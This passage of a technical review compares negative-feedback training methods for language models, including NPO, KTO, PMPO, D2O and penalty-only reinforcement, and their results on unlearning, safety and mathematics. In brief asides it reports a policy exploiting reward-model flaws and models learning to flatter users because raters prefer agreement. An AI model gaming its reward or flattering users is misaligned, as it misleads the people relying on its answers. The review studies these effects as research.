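| KTO | βσ(βr)(1 − σ(βr)) | 0.011 | 0.025 | 0.0007 |

NPO and KTO both push less on a bad answer once it has become unlikely, and their push weakens in a similar way. But NPO, like BCO, pushes harder on a bad answer that has become more likely than it was at the start (r = 20), so it lacks KTO's partial protection against wrong labels.

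If each step lowers the log-ratio by exactly the weight, gradient ascent reaches −50 after 50 steps and −100 after 100. NPO with β = 0.1 takes about 760 steps to reach −50 and about 110,000 to reach −100, because its weight fades as the log-ratio falls. Zhang and colleagues prove the general version for logistic regression when the examples to forget barely overlap: the distance from the starting model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

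### NPO's record in unlearning

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat. They compared each unlearned model with one trained from the start without the forgotten authors, and counted forgetting as meaningful if a statistical test failed to distinguish the two models (p > 0.05). Failing to detect a difference is weaker than showing there is none. On the 5% task, only versions of NPO passed. On the 10% task, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retained authors both passed and preserved most of the model's general ability. Gradient ascent, DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer, and KTO all failed. With the NPO and ordinary training terms reweighted, the combined method passed even when the task was to forget 90% of the authors.

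They reported every method at its best epoch, which if anything favours gradient ascent, because its quality peaks and then collapses. NPO was a clear advance in 2024 and became a standard baseline. Later papers concentrated on the problems it left unsolved.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Asked which language an invented author writes in, the model originally answered that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After NPO, the probability score for that answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and the word overlap between the model's answer and the original fell from 1.00 to 0.20. By these standard metrics the model had mostly forgotten the fact, but its new answer was "She mainly writes in English." Across the dataset, a model judge also rated NPO's answers much closer in meaning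 to the originals than those of a model that had never seen the data.

Their fix has the model produce its most confident answers to the same prompts and adds these to the bad examples. Over nine combinations of model size and task, this raised a combined score for forgetting and general ability by 0.01 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The benefit was clearer on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. NPO lowered the biology score to 0.27, close to the 0.25 expected from random guessing, but general knowledge on MMLU fell from 0.58 to 0.44. With the fix, the biology score was 0.26 and the MMLU score was 0.54. The fix suits unlearning, where any informed answer is unwelcome, but it would be a bad idea for a log of thumbs-down ratings, because the model's next most confident answer might be the right one.

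*Simplicity Prevails* (2024) argues that measuring against the reference model biases NPO, and replaces the log-ratio with the answer's average log-probability per token. The paper reports that this version, SimNPO, beats NPO on three benchmarks and better resists attempts to retrain the model on the forgotten material. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) finds that SimNPO often drifts far from the original model and loses much of its ability, because the loss has no term to limit the drift. Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite problem on TOFU. At the 10% task, SimNPO kept general ability at 0.70 or above but forgot much less than NPO, and it had the lower combined score in all nine settings. These results are hard to reconcile unless the balance between forgetting and ability depends heavily on tuning, so I would not conclude that either loss is better.

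### Where the removed probability goes

Any probability a bad answer loses goes to other answers to the same prompt. The NPO loss includes only the bad answer's probability. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes that NPO, unlike DPO, does not require the developer to specify what the model should answer instead. This is convenient, but it means the model's existing tendencies determine which answers become more likely.

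In the simplest case, training lowers one token's logit and leaves the rest unchanged. The other tokens then share the freed probability in proportion to what they had. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) shows that removing a target token with probability p_t raises a token with probability p_s to p_s / (1 − p_t). If a rude chatbot gives "idiot" 0.90 and "fool" 0.06, removing "idiot" entirely raises "fool" to 0.60. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) defines a target distribution that sets the unwanted token to zero and keeps the others in their old proportions, so it would also raise "fool" to 0.60.

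Real gradient steps don't leave the other logits alone. Gradient ascent raises each of them in proportion to its token's probability, so the favourites gain most. Here is one step of size 1 on a bad token that was already unlikely:

| Token | Before | After gradient ascent or NPO | After unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.601 |
| Second choice | 0.300 | 0.253 | 0.300 |
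| Third choice | 0.090 | 0.062 | 0.090 |
| Bad token | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

The bad token's probability was only 0.01, but the most likely token gained 0.083, mostly from tokens that nobody had labelled bad. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it is worse when the bad output was less likely to begin with. Thumbs-downs on another model's answers are especially risky because the policy would rarely have written those answers, so the update mainly reinforces the policy's most likely answer, good or bad. The unlikelihood loss avoids this because it barely changes the policy when the bad answer is already unlikely.

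Results for full-length answers are less consistent. Li and colleagues tracked groups of alternative answers during training and found that gradient ascent and NPO both first raised the probability of the most likely group. The increase lasted under NPO but disappeared under gradient ascent as the model broke down. *ReLearn* (2025) instead reports that both methods spread probability over random tokens, and proposes training on relevant replacement answers that leave out the sensitive facts. The two findings may describe different stages of training, since repeatedly lowering the probability of a model's top choices eventually leaves no sensible ones.

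Probability can also shift to an answer with the opposite meaning. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models with DPO on single prompts with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained probability. They attribute this to the similar internal representations of "No" and "Never", which mean that lowering the probability of one also lowers the other's.

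Razin and colleagues then used DPO again to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts in their datasets, both answers in the pair were refusals, so the training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another and weakened refusal in general. Adding an SFT term on the preferred answers prevented the drop, and keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers worked better still. A loss on the rejected refusal alone would not even have a preferred answer to push up, as DPO does, but they did not test one.

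Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, takes the optimistic view that errors are discrete and can in principle be listed, so ruling them out one by one leaves probability only on acceptable answers. This is a position paper without experiments, and Cheng concedes that helpfulness and tone may need positive examples. The argument holds if the labels cover the errors the model is inclined to make. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to one wrong answer to a sum, 0.4 to another and 0.1 to the right answer. If training removes the first and the other two keep their proportions, the right answer rises to 0.2 and the second wrong answer to 0.8, so someone has to notice and label the second wrong answer too.

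## Training on bad examples alone

Training on only thumbs-down examples can improve a model that answers well some of the time, because making bad answers less likely leaves good ones as a larger share of its output. It is hard to do this without making the model's other answers worse.

### Imitating everything except the failures

*Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) presents PMPO, a Google DeepMind method named after MPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper derives a way to train on bad examples by starting from an objective for good examples and rewriting it in terms of bad ones.

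Suppose the reference model has two good answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a bad one with probability 0.6. If we discard the bad answer and rescale, the good ones have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. In general, if F is the reference model's failure rate on the prompt, the rescaled distribution is:

q(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · p(good|x,y) / (1 − F)

The policy should imitate q, so training maximizes the average of log π(y|x) over answers drawn from q. With good examples, this is ordinary SFT. To use bad examples instead, replace p(good|x,y) with 1 − p(bad|x,y), which splits the average into two sums:

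[Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · log π(y|x) − Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · p(bad|x,y) · log π(y|x)] / (1 − F)

The first sum equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant. The second is F times the average of log π over the reference model's bad answers. Multiplying everything by (1 − F)/F doesn't change the best policy for the prompt, and gives the objective to maximize:

−(average of log π(y|x) over bad answers) − (1/F) · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

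The first term is the gradient ascent of the previous section. The KL term averages over the reference model's answers, whereas the usual penalty on drift averages over the policy's. The KL term therefore trains the policy to imitate the reference model's answers, good or bad, while the first term makes rejected answers less likely. The policy keeps producing good answers because the reference model produces them and nobody has rejected them.

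Training a model to lower the log-probability log π of bad examples has no optimum without a KL term, because log π can fall forever. Training on good examples doesn't need the term, because a probability can't exceed one, so imitation has a finite optimum.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace 1/F with a single constant, w, for all prompts. In the example, 1/F is 1.67, and setting w to this value removes the bad answer exactly. A weight of 2 leaves it with a probability of 0.20, and a weight of 5 leaves it with 0.50. Below 1.67 the objective has no maximum, because making the bad answer rarer always raises the objective by more than the KL term lowers it. The resulting policy gets worse as w shrinks further. If gradient steps adjust each answer's logit separately, the good answers settle at 0.80 and 0.20 with a weight of 1.5, close to the target, but with a weight of 1.2 the rarer good answer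 disappears along with the bad one.

### What PMPO learned from each kind of example

In most of the experiments, the policy produced four answers or actions at a time, and the best two counted as good. This fixes F at 0.5, so 1/F is 2, which is the weight Abdolmaleki and colleagues used when training on bad examples alone.

On simulated robot control tasks, they varied the KL term's weight, w, from 0 to 2. Training on bad examples alone worked only with weights above 1, and without the KL term it could quickly collapse. Training on good examples alone worked about equally well at every weight. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, derive a matching threshold for a simplified policy. When bad examples have more weight than good ones, training has a stable end point only if the penalty for leaving the reference model has a weight greater than the difference.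 With no good examples and a weight of 1 on the bad ones, the penalty's weight must therefore exceed 1.

The language experiment trained Gemma 2B on 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with a reward model ranking four fresh answers to each. The policy improved with good examples alone, bad examples alone or both, and it learned fastest with both. Training on bad examples alone again required a KL weight above 1. GPT-4 preferred the trained models' answers to the original model's. However, the version trained on both kinds of example began to exploit flaws in the reward model partway through training, and its win rate fell.

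Real thumbs-downs would be harder to use. The exact weight is 10 on a prompt where the model fails 10% of the time and 1.11 where it fails 90% of the time. A log with one rated answer per prompt doesn't contain the failure rate, so a constant weight will be too low for some prompts and too high for others. The derivation also assumes that the bad answers come from the reference model. If they come from another model, there may be little or nothing to subtract.

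One experiment did use fixed data with a single label per situation. Abdolmaleki and colleagues took 140,000 recorded episodes of a robot arm stacking objects and used a value function trained on all the data to label actions in the first 40,000 as good or bad.

| Training data | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all episodes | 24 |
| Actions labelled good | 27 |
| Imitation of all episodes, plus actions labelled good | 26 |
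| Imitation of all episodes, plus actions labelled bad | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

Labels on bad episodes raised the reward far more than labels on good ones, but the dataset made this result more likely. The episodes came from a training run that continued until the robot had mastered the task, so the first 40,000 contained few successes. The other 100,000 presumably contained many, and the imitation term trained the policy on them without labels. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to make the effect strong.

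### Contrasting bad answers with the model's own

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, were looking for a way around unreliable good labels. In safety datasets the preferred answer in a pair is often only slightly less harmful than the rejected one, and DPO makes it more likely all the same. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), discards the preferred answers and uses K of the model's own answers, y₁ to y_K, in their place:

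L_D2O = −log σ((β/K) · Σ_i r(x,y_i) − β · r(x,y_bad))

This is the DPO loss with an average over the model's own answers as the preferred side. (The general formula allows separate scaling factors and reference models for the two sides, but the experiments used the same ones.)

D2O averages the rewards of the model's own answers inside the loss, which limits the damage if one of them happens to be harmful. Suppose the human-labelled bad answer has an implied reward of 0, ten of the model's answers have a reward of 1, and an eleventh, harmful one has a reward of −3. If DPO pairs each of the eleven with the bad answer, the harmful one gets a gradient weight of 0.95 and the others get 0.27 each, because DPO gives the most weight to the pairs whose ranking is most wrong. D2O gives all eleven the same weight, 0.35 before dividing by K, the number of model answers.

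The experiments started from Alpaca-7B, a model already trained to follow instructions. Duan and colleagues used about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. For each prompt, they used one answer that people had marked as worse and eleven answers sampled from the model. When sampling, they added instructions to the prompt, including some to behave morally. Reward models scored each trained model for harmfulness and helpfulness, and GPT-4 compared it with the original Alpaca.

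| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca-7B) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent on the bad answers | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| SFT on the human-preferred answers | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35.1% |
| DPO on the human pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO on the full dataset, about 330,000 examples | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2% |
| DPO on the same data as D2O | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
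| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| D2O without the model's own answers | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| D2O without the added instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

A win rate below 50% does not always mean a worse model, because many comparisons were ties. D2O was also less harmful than the other baselines, which included three variants of DPO and a model that imitated its own instructed answers, but not KTO. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, was almost unchanged, at 38.7 compared with 38.6 for Alpaca. Two people who rated answers to 200 prompts without knowing their source also found D2O the least harmful, and about as helpful as DPO trained on the full dataset.

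The bottom two rows show how the method learns what a good answer is. Without the model's own answers, the loss is the same as that of Negative Preference Optimization, apart from a scaling factor, and most of the safety gain disappears. Without the added instructions, almost all of the gain disappears, because Alpaca's unprompted answers are too harmful to contrast with the bad ones. People labelled only bad answers, so the description of a good answer came from the instructions.

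D2O made Alpaca less helpful, and Duan and colleagues list the drop among their limitations. In an experiment on Phi-3-mini, they added good answers that GPT-4o had checked. This raised helpfulness from −2.16 to 0.78 but barely changed harmfulness, which went from −15.13 to −15.35, so negative labels were enough for most of the safety gain in this test.

### Penalizing wrong answers in mathematics

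Safety training mostly removes behavior, but Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether penalties alone could also make a model better at mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers. Negative sample reinforcement trains only on the wrong solutions, lowering their probability, while positive sample reinforcement trains only on the right ones, raising theirs.

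They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 46.7 |
| Right solutions only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 21.7 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 29.3 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 28.4 | 50.0 |
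| Both, with right solutions at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 29.7 | 56.7 |

Penalizing wrong solutions alone raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO, and preserved the original model's success rate over 256 attempts. Training on correct solutions lowered that rate because the model concentrated on a few solutions and lost others. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are less certain because the test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

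Much of the improvement came from ability the model already had. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode switched off. Penalties raised its single-attempt score on MATH to 94.0, but the untrained model already scored 94.5 with thinking switched on. Their gradient analysis supports this, since it shows that the probability taken from wrong tokens goes mainly to alternatives the model already favored.

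### Why fresh samples make a difference

Zhu and colleagues used no KL penalty and found that training worked better without one, although PMPO needs one and gradient ascent on fixed data collapses. They could omit it because their wrong solutions came from the current policy. When a wrong solution has probability 0.5, about four of every eight samples contain it. At probability 0.01, it appears about once in twelve batches of eight, so the average push against it is close to zero. In a fixed log, the same wrong solution appears on every pass through the data, however unlikely the policy has become to produce it.

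With fresh samples, penalizing wrong answers and rewarding right ones even amount to the same objective. The two probabilities must sum to one:

probability of a right answer = 1 − probability of a wrong answer

Lowering the total probability of wrong answers therefore raises the total for right ones by the same amount, so with exact gradients, penalizing wrong answers and rewarding right ones would be identical. They differ in practice because training samples only eight solutions per problem, takes several steps on each batch and clips large changes. Suppose two right solutions are equally likely and only one of them is among the eight. Rewarding right solutions makes that one more likely and the other less likely, so the first is more likely to be sampled again. Penalizing the wrong solutions makes both right ones more likely. This would explain the loss of variety in the table, though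 nobody has isolated this cause.

The equivalence fails for a fixed log, because the probability removed from logged mistakes can move to mistakes outside the log. A developer who can generate new answers with the model and check them is therefore much better off than one who has only a log of thumbs-downs. The checker also labels every sample, so the developer knows which answers are right even when training doesn't use them.

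Huo and colleagues studied the fixed case by training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a frozen set of right and wrong solutions to puzzles that require combining four numbers into a target number. Trained on only the right solutions, the model solved 14.0% of puzzles within eight attempts. Adding the wrong ones at a constant reduced weight gave 14.2%, and lowering their weight as the model became less likely to produce them gave 15.7%. The old mistakes therefore helped somewhat, but these runs also included right solutions, which kept the policy from drifting.

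Reinforcement learning systems often reuse samples for several updates, so they fall between the two cases. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports that when samples are stale, tokens from poor answers become far less likely shortly before training collapses. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) drops the penalties and updates only on better-than-average answers. This method performed best where the usual methods collapsed, and about as well as they did elsewhere.

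Training on penalties alone can fail even with fresh samples. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of steps of penalizing wrong solutions, but not when they also rewarded right solutions at a tenth of the weight. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models, and the result depended heavily on the starting model. Penalties alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though less than using both kinds of solution, and made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B worse. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward fluctuated without lasting progress until the model produced garbled text.

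### Are prohibitions better than preferences?

Cheng argues that "what is wrong" is a better question to train on than "which is better", and cites D2O, negative sample reinforcement and KTO as evidence. According to Cheng, no finite set of comparisons can capture what counts as better, because it depends on the reader, the purpose and many qualities that trade off against each other. Models then learn shortcuts, such as agreeing with the user, because raters sometimes prefer flattery to a correct answer. But a thumbs-down has the same weakness, since a user who dislikes being contradicted can reject a correct reply. Cheng also compares subjective preferences with checkable errors, which doesn't separate the effect of using negative labels from the effect of using reliable ones. Positive labels can be just as reliable, for example when they mark a correct final answer to a math problem.

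The next premise is that errors are discrete, independent, verifiable and stable across contexts. Cheng draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that one counterexample refutes a general claim but no number of confirmations proves it. Software tests do work this way. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found that code failing a public test was always wrong, but 20% to 67% of the code that passed was also wrong, depending on the benchmark. When a model checked its own mathematics, 96% to 97% of its rejections were correct, but 44% to 46% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

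Xu and colleagues therefore trained only on rejected answers, using the loss from Negative Preference Optimization on fresh samples. The share of CodeContests programming problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in 512 attempts rose from 51.1% to 67.0%, whereas GRPO, which also rewarded the unreliable passes, lowered it to 48.5%. With a single attempt, GRPO did better, raising the success rate from 25.0% to 37.2%, compared with 26.9% for training on rejections. Ignoring the good labels can therefore give much lower first-try accuracy than using both, even where the bad labels are clearly more reliable.

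Safety judgments fit the premise less well than software tests do. Stating the toxic dose of a medicine is appropriate when a nurse asks but may be dangerous when the person asking is in distress. Duan and colleagues also concede that human labels of harmful answers contain errors.

Cheng's claim that ruling out errors eventually leaves only acceptable answers also assumes that a new prohibition never brings back answers that an earlier one ruled out. This is true of a filter that blocks outputs, but training changes parameters that all answers share, and the garbled text from Qwen3-8B-Base was a new error that appeared while training suppressed old ones. An evasive reply may also break no prohibition and still be a poor answer, and D2O's lower helpfulness suggests that avoiding harm is not enough.

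The last premise is that a pretrained model is competent enough to fill the remaining space with good answers. The experiments support this premise best. PMPO keeps good answers in the proportions the reference model gave them, D2O depends on the model's own instructed answers, and Qwen3-4B recovered an ability it already had. The premise also limits the thesis, because if the reference model always fails on a prompt, 1 − F is zero and PMPO has no target to imitate. Xu and colleagues build this limit into their method by multiplying the loss on each prompt by the share of its 16 samples that passed the check, so a prompt on which every sample failed has no effect.

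Cheng also predicts that more capable models will give shorter and denser answers, because they have learned what to leave out. Tang and colleagues observed the opposite effect on length in training, where penalties made solutions longer and rewards for correct ones made them shorter. This result doesn't support the prediction, but it doesn't refute it either, because long reasoning in mathematics differs from padding in a chat reply.

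KTO only weakly supports the thesis. Cheng cites its heavier weighting of losses, but neither its default weights nor the usual recommended ones favor undesirable examples. In mathematics, the mixtures that worked better did give penalties more weight. Zhu and colleagues weighted correct solutions a tenth as much as incorrect ones, and Tang and colleagues got their best validation results weighting them half as much. Neither group got its best overall results with correct solutions weighted at zero.

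## Single labels against pairs on the same data

A developer who already has preference pairs can train on them directly with DPO, or split each pair into a desirable and an undesirable example and train with KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO did as well as DPO or better, even though splitting discards the record of which answers were paired, and they called this surprising. Later work with more careful tuning mostly favors training on the pairs.

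### From 1 to 30 billion parameters

Ethayarajh and colleagues' largest experiment reused the seven Pythia and Llama models, the three preference datasets and the GPT-4 judge from their comparison of human-aware losses. When SFT came first, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size, from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. When they skipped SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. No Pythia model showed a significant difference. They suggest that the gap appears only above a minimum model capacity, but parameter count alone can't explain it, because the largest Pythia model is bigger than Llama-7B.

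Much of the gap without SFT arises because the DPO-trained models rambled and invented further turns of the conversation, while the judge's instructions favored concise answers. KTO kept answers at about their previous length, probably because it raises the probability of a good answer as a whole, including the point where it stops. DPO can reduce its loss even while the preferred answer becomes less likely.

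Llama-13B and Llama-30B trained with KTO alone were competitive with versions that had SFT first, and KTO was the only method in the study with this result. Roughly the same was true of the newer Llama-3 8B, which scored 11.25% on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 without SFT and 10.59% with it, though its GSM8K score was 2.3 points lower without SFT.

### Zephyr on UltraFeedback

The most cited results come from training Zephyr-β-SFT for one pass over UltraFeedback. The last column gives results for a version of KTO trained on only one answer from each pair.

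| Test | SFT model | DPO | KTO | KTO, one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| TydiQA | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| MMLU | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| Average | 35.9 | 36.1 | 39.9 | 39.7 |

KTO's 13.5-point lead on GSM8K is too large to attribute to chance, even if the test had only 200 problems. The two methods nearly tied on HumanEval and MMLU, and KTO was 5.3 points behind on TydiQA.

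Halving KTO's data to one answer per pair lowered its average score by only 0.2 points. With the full data, KTO may have had an unfair advantage over DPO. All runs used a batch size of 32, and if that meant 32 pairs for DPO but 32 answers for KTO, then KTO made twice as many updates in its single pass. The one-answer run had only as many examples as DPO had pairs, so it lacked this advantage, and it still scored 10 points higher than DPO on GSM8K.

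### One answer per prompt on OpenAssistant

Ethayarajh and colleagues repeated the test with Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, where the replies to a prompt don't depend on each other, so a single reply resembles data that never came in pairs. They kept one reply per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data because many prompts have several. GPT-4 compared each model's output with the reply that would have been the SFT target.

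| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B with DPO | 60.0% |
| Mistral-7B with KTO, all answers | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B with KTO, one answer per prompt | 63.1% |
| Official instruction-tuned Mistral-7B | 62.1% |

The 90% intervals are three to four points either way, so the one-answer version was not clearly better than DPO. It still performed about as well with 28% of the data, which is a good result for KTO.

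The difference between KTO and DPO was larger with human judges. Workers at an annotation service received 256 OpenAssistant prompts and chose between the model's reply and the dataset's. They skipped prompts that needed special knowledge, such as coding, which left 214 comparisons for each method. They preferred the KTO model's reply in 72.9% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 62.1%, a significant difference at the 5% level.

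The workers agreed with GPT-4 on 68.7% of judgments for KTO and 65.9% for DPO. Two judges with the same overall win rates would agree on about 57% and 52% if they decided independently, so GPT-4 is a rather weak substitute for a human judge on any one comparison. The human evaluation is therefore the better evidence for KTO, though it covers only one base model and one dataset.

### What a split pair labels

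All these runs on paired data labeled every preferred answer good and every rejected one bad. Suppose each answer has an even chance of being acceptable, independently of the other. Then both answers are bad in a quarter of the pairs and both are good in another quarter, and each of those pairs gets one wrong label. A quarter of all labels are therefore wrong by an absolute standard. If some prompts are hard and others easy, the answers to a prompt tend to be good or bad together, and the share of wrong labels rises toward a half.

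The labels made from pairs are wrong only as absolute ratings. They are as good a guide as the original comparison to which of two answers the policy should favor, and that comparison already accounts for how hard the prompt was. The conversion was therefore not necessarily a handicap for KTO, though Ethayarajh and colleagues expect that a more careful one would give better results.

The one-answer test keeps this help, because a reply still counts as desirable only if somebody ranked it above another reply to the same prompt, even when the other reply is no longer in the data. With one answer drawn at random from each pair, the chance of a "good" label is 50% on easy and hard prompts alike. Real thumbs-ups are more common on prompts the model handles well, so a policy can learn the topic instead of the quality. The test therefore shows that KTO doesn't need both answers in the data, but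 not that ratings given without any comparison would work as well.

### Shared settings and what they hide

Most of these experiments used DPO's default learning rate for both methods, which should have favored DPO because KTO usually needs a higher rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues also used a β of 0.1 for both, which they say works best for DPO in most settings.

DPO may not have been at its best on Zephyr, where it raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by only 1.4 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues later used nearly the same recipe, training Mistral-7B with SFT on UltraChat and then on preferences from UltraFeedback. They searched over six values of β and four learning rates, and the best β for DPO was 0.005, a twentieth of the KTO paper's value. With that β, DPO raised the win rate without length correction from 3.6% to more than 18%. Sampling and judging differed between the two studies, so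 the figures aren't directly comparable, but a DPO run that barely improves on its starting point is still a weak baseline for KTO.

Shared hyperparameters can also hurt KTO. In the 2024 version of the BCO paper, Jung and colleagues trained StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B on pairs with the same hyperparameters throughout. On Anthropic-HH, a set of human comparisons, KTO improved the win rate over the SFT model by only about half as much as DPO did. Anthropic-HH was also one of the three datasets in the KTO paper's experiment on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, so the two groups got conflicting results on overlapping data. If KTO needs a higher learning rate than DPO, that could explain some or all of the shortfall.

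*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) continues this practice. It trains both DPO and KTO at a learning rate of 5e-7, a tenth of what KTO's developers recommend, while ORPO gets 5e-6. The study uses LoRA, which updates only small added matrices, but the KTO recommendation covers that case too. A low score for KTO under these settings would be weak evidence about single labels. Arcan's low score for KTO is even weaker evidence, since that training run had evidently collapsed.

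In other reports, the two methods perform similarly. KTO was less than a point behind DPO in the offline runs by Liu and colleagues described earlier. *ConfPO* (2025) lists KTO among the many variants that have shown no consistent advantage over DPO, though this is a comment on the literature, not a new test.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, evaluated separate qualities instead of one overall win rate. They trained LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO on a mixture of ordinary instructions and safety data. On prompts unlike the training data, DPO and KTO gave the most factual answers, with KTO ahead at low sampling temperatures and DPO at high ones. PPO and DPO scored highest on safety. Llama-3.1-70B judged the answers, and its safety verdicts matched those of human annotators 98.4% of the time.

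For the safety comparison, Janiak and colleagues chose training pairs in which people had marked one answer safe and the other unsafe, so splitting the pairs should have produced correct labels. KTO still did worse than DPO, so wrong labels from splitting can't explain that result.

### Tuning each method separately

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the most careful comparison. They trained models on the same pairs with eight losses, four that subtract one answer's score from the other's and four that score each answer on its own, and tuned β and the learning rate for each. The eight included APO-Zero, which is KTO with z0 = 0 and equal weights, but not KTO itself.

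The table also includes ORPO and ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning). Both score an answer by its odds, the length-adjusted probability of producing it divided by the probability of not producing it. They use the same logarithmic curve, and the versions tested here differ only in that ORPO subtracts one answer's score from the other's while ASFT treats the two scores separately, so comparing them is an almost ideal test of pairing. The Llama columns give length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates after training on UltraFeedback, and the Qwen columns give average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

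| Loss | Uses the pair | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B, math | Qwen2.5 14B, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | No | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| ORPO | Yes | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| ASFT | No | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

At 8 billion parameters, every loss that used the pairs beat every loss that did not, on all four instruction-following measures. The average gap on AlpacaEval 2 was 5.1 points. If using the pairs made no difference, a separation this complete would occur by chance once in 70 times. The separation also held for Mistral-7B. Averaging each method's three best settings gave the same separation, so it didn't depend on a single lucky run.

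The gap was small or absent in most other tests. The 3-billion-parameter model gave mixed results on UltraFeedback. On Reddit summaries, an easier task, it reached 92.6% with APO-Zero and 91.2% with DPO. In mathematics, the two groups were comparable at 7 billion parameters but differed clearly at 14 billion. The mathematics benchmarks have checkable answers, so a judge's preferences can't explain that difference.

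The best settings for APO-Zero contradict the advice to train KTO at a higher learning rate than DPO. At 8 billion parameters, its best learning rate was 3e-7, less than a third of DPO's 1e-6 and the lowest value in the search. Its best β was 0.003. At that β, an answer keeps at least half its maximum weight until it is nearly 590 nats from the baseline, compared with 18 nats at β = 0.1. Unless the log-ratios grew enormous, the loss was nearly linear, so the fading gradient that supposedly protects KTO from bad labels had very little effect. The advice about learning rates probably holds only for larger values of β.

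The absence of KTO's z0 is unlikely to explain the 3.7-point gap between APO-Zero and DPO, because dropping z0 in the Zephyr ablation lowered KTO's AlpacaEval 2 score by only 0.4 points. A more serious limitation of the comparison is that none of the four single-answer losses had a baseline that adjusts during training. BCO has one, and Jung and colleagues found that it brought the classifier loss level with DPO in most settings. The comparison shows that pairs beat single labels with a fixed baseline, but BCO might have done better than the four losses tested.

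### Why pairs might help

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to the general level of scores on each prompt. A loss on pairs is unaffected by that level, whereas a loss on single answers keeps pushing the model to change it. They argue that this uses up capacity the model needs for harder comparisons.

A very small neural network illustrates the difference between a loss on pairs and a loss on single answers. Each prompt is a random number with two answers, and the network's input is the prompt and the quality of one answer, also a number. For half the prompts, 0.9 is added to the quality of both answers, which doesn't change which one is better. To satisfy a loss on pairs, the network only needs to give higher-quality answers higher scores. To satisfy a loss on single answers, it must also learn that the dividing line between good and bad is 0.9 higher for those prompts.

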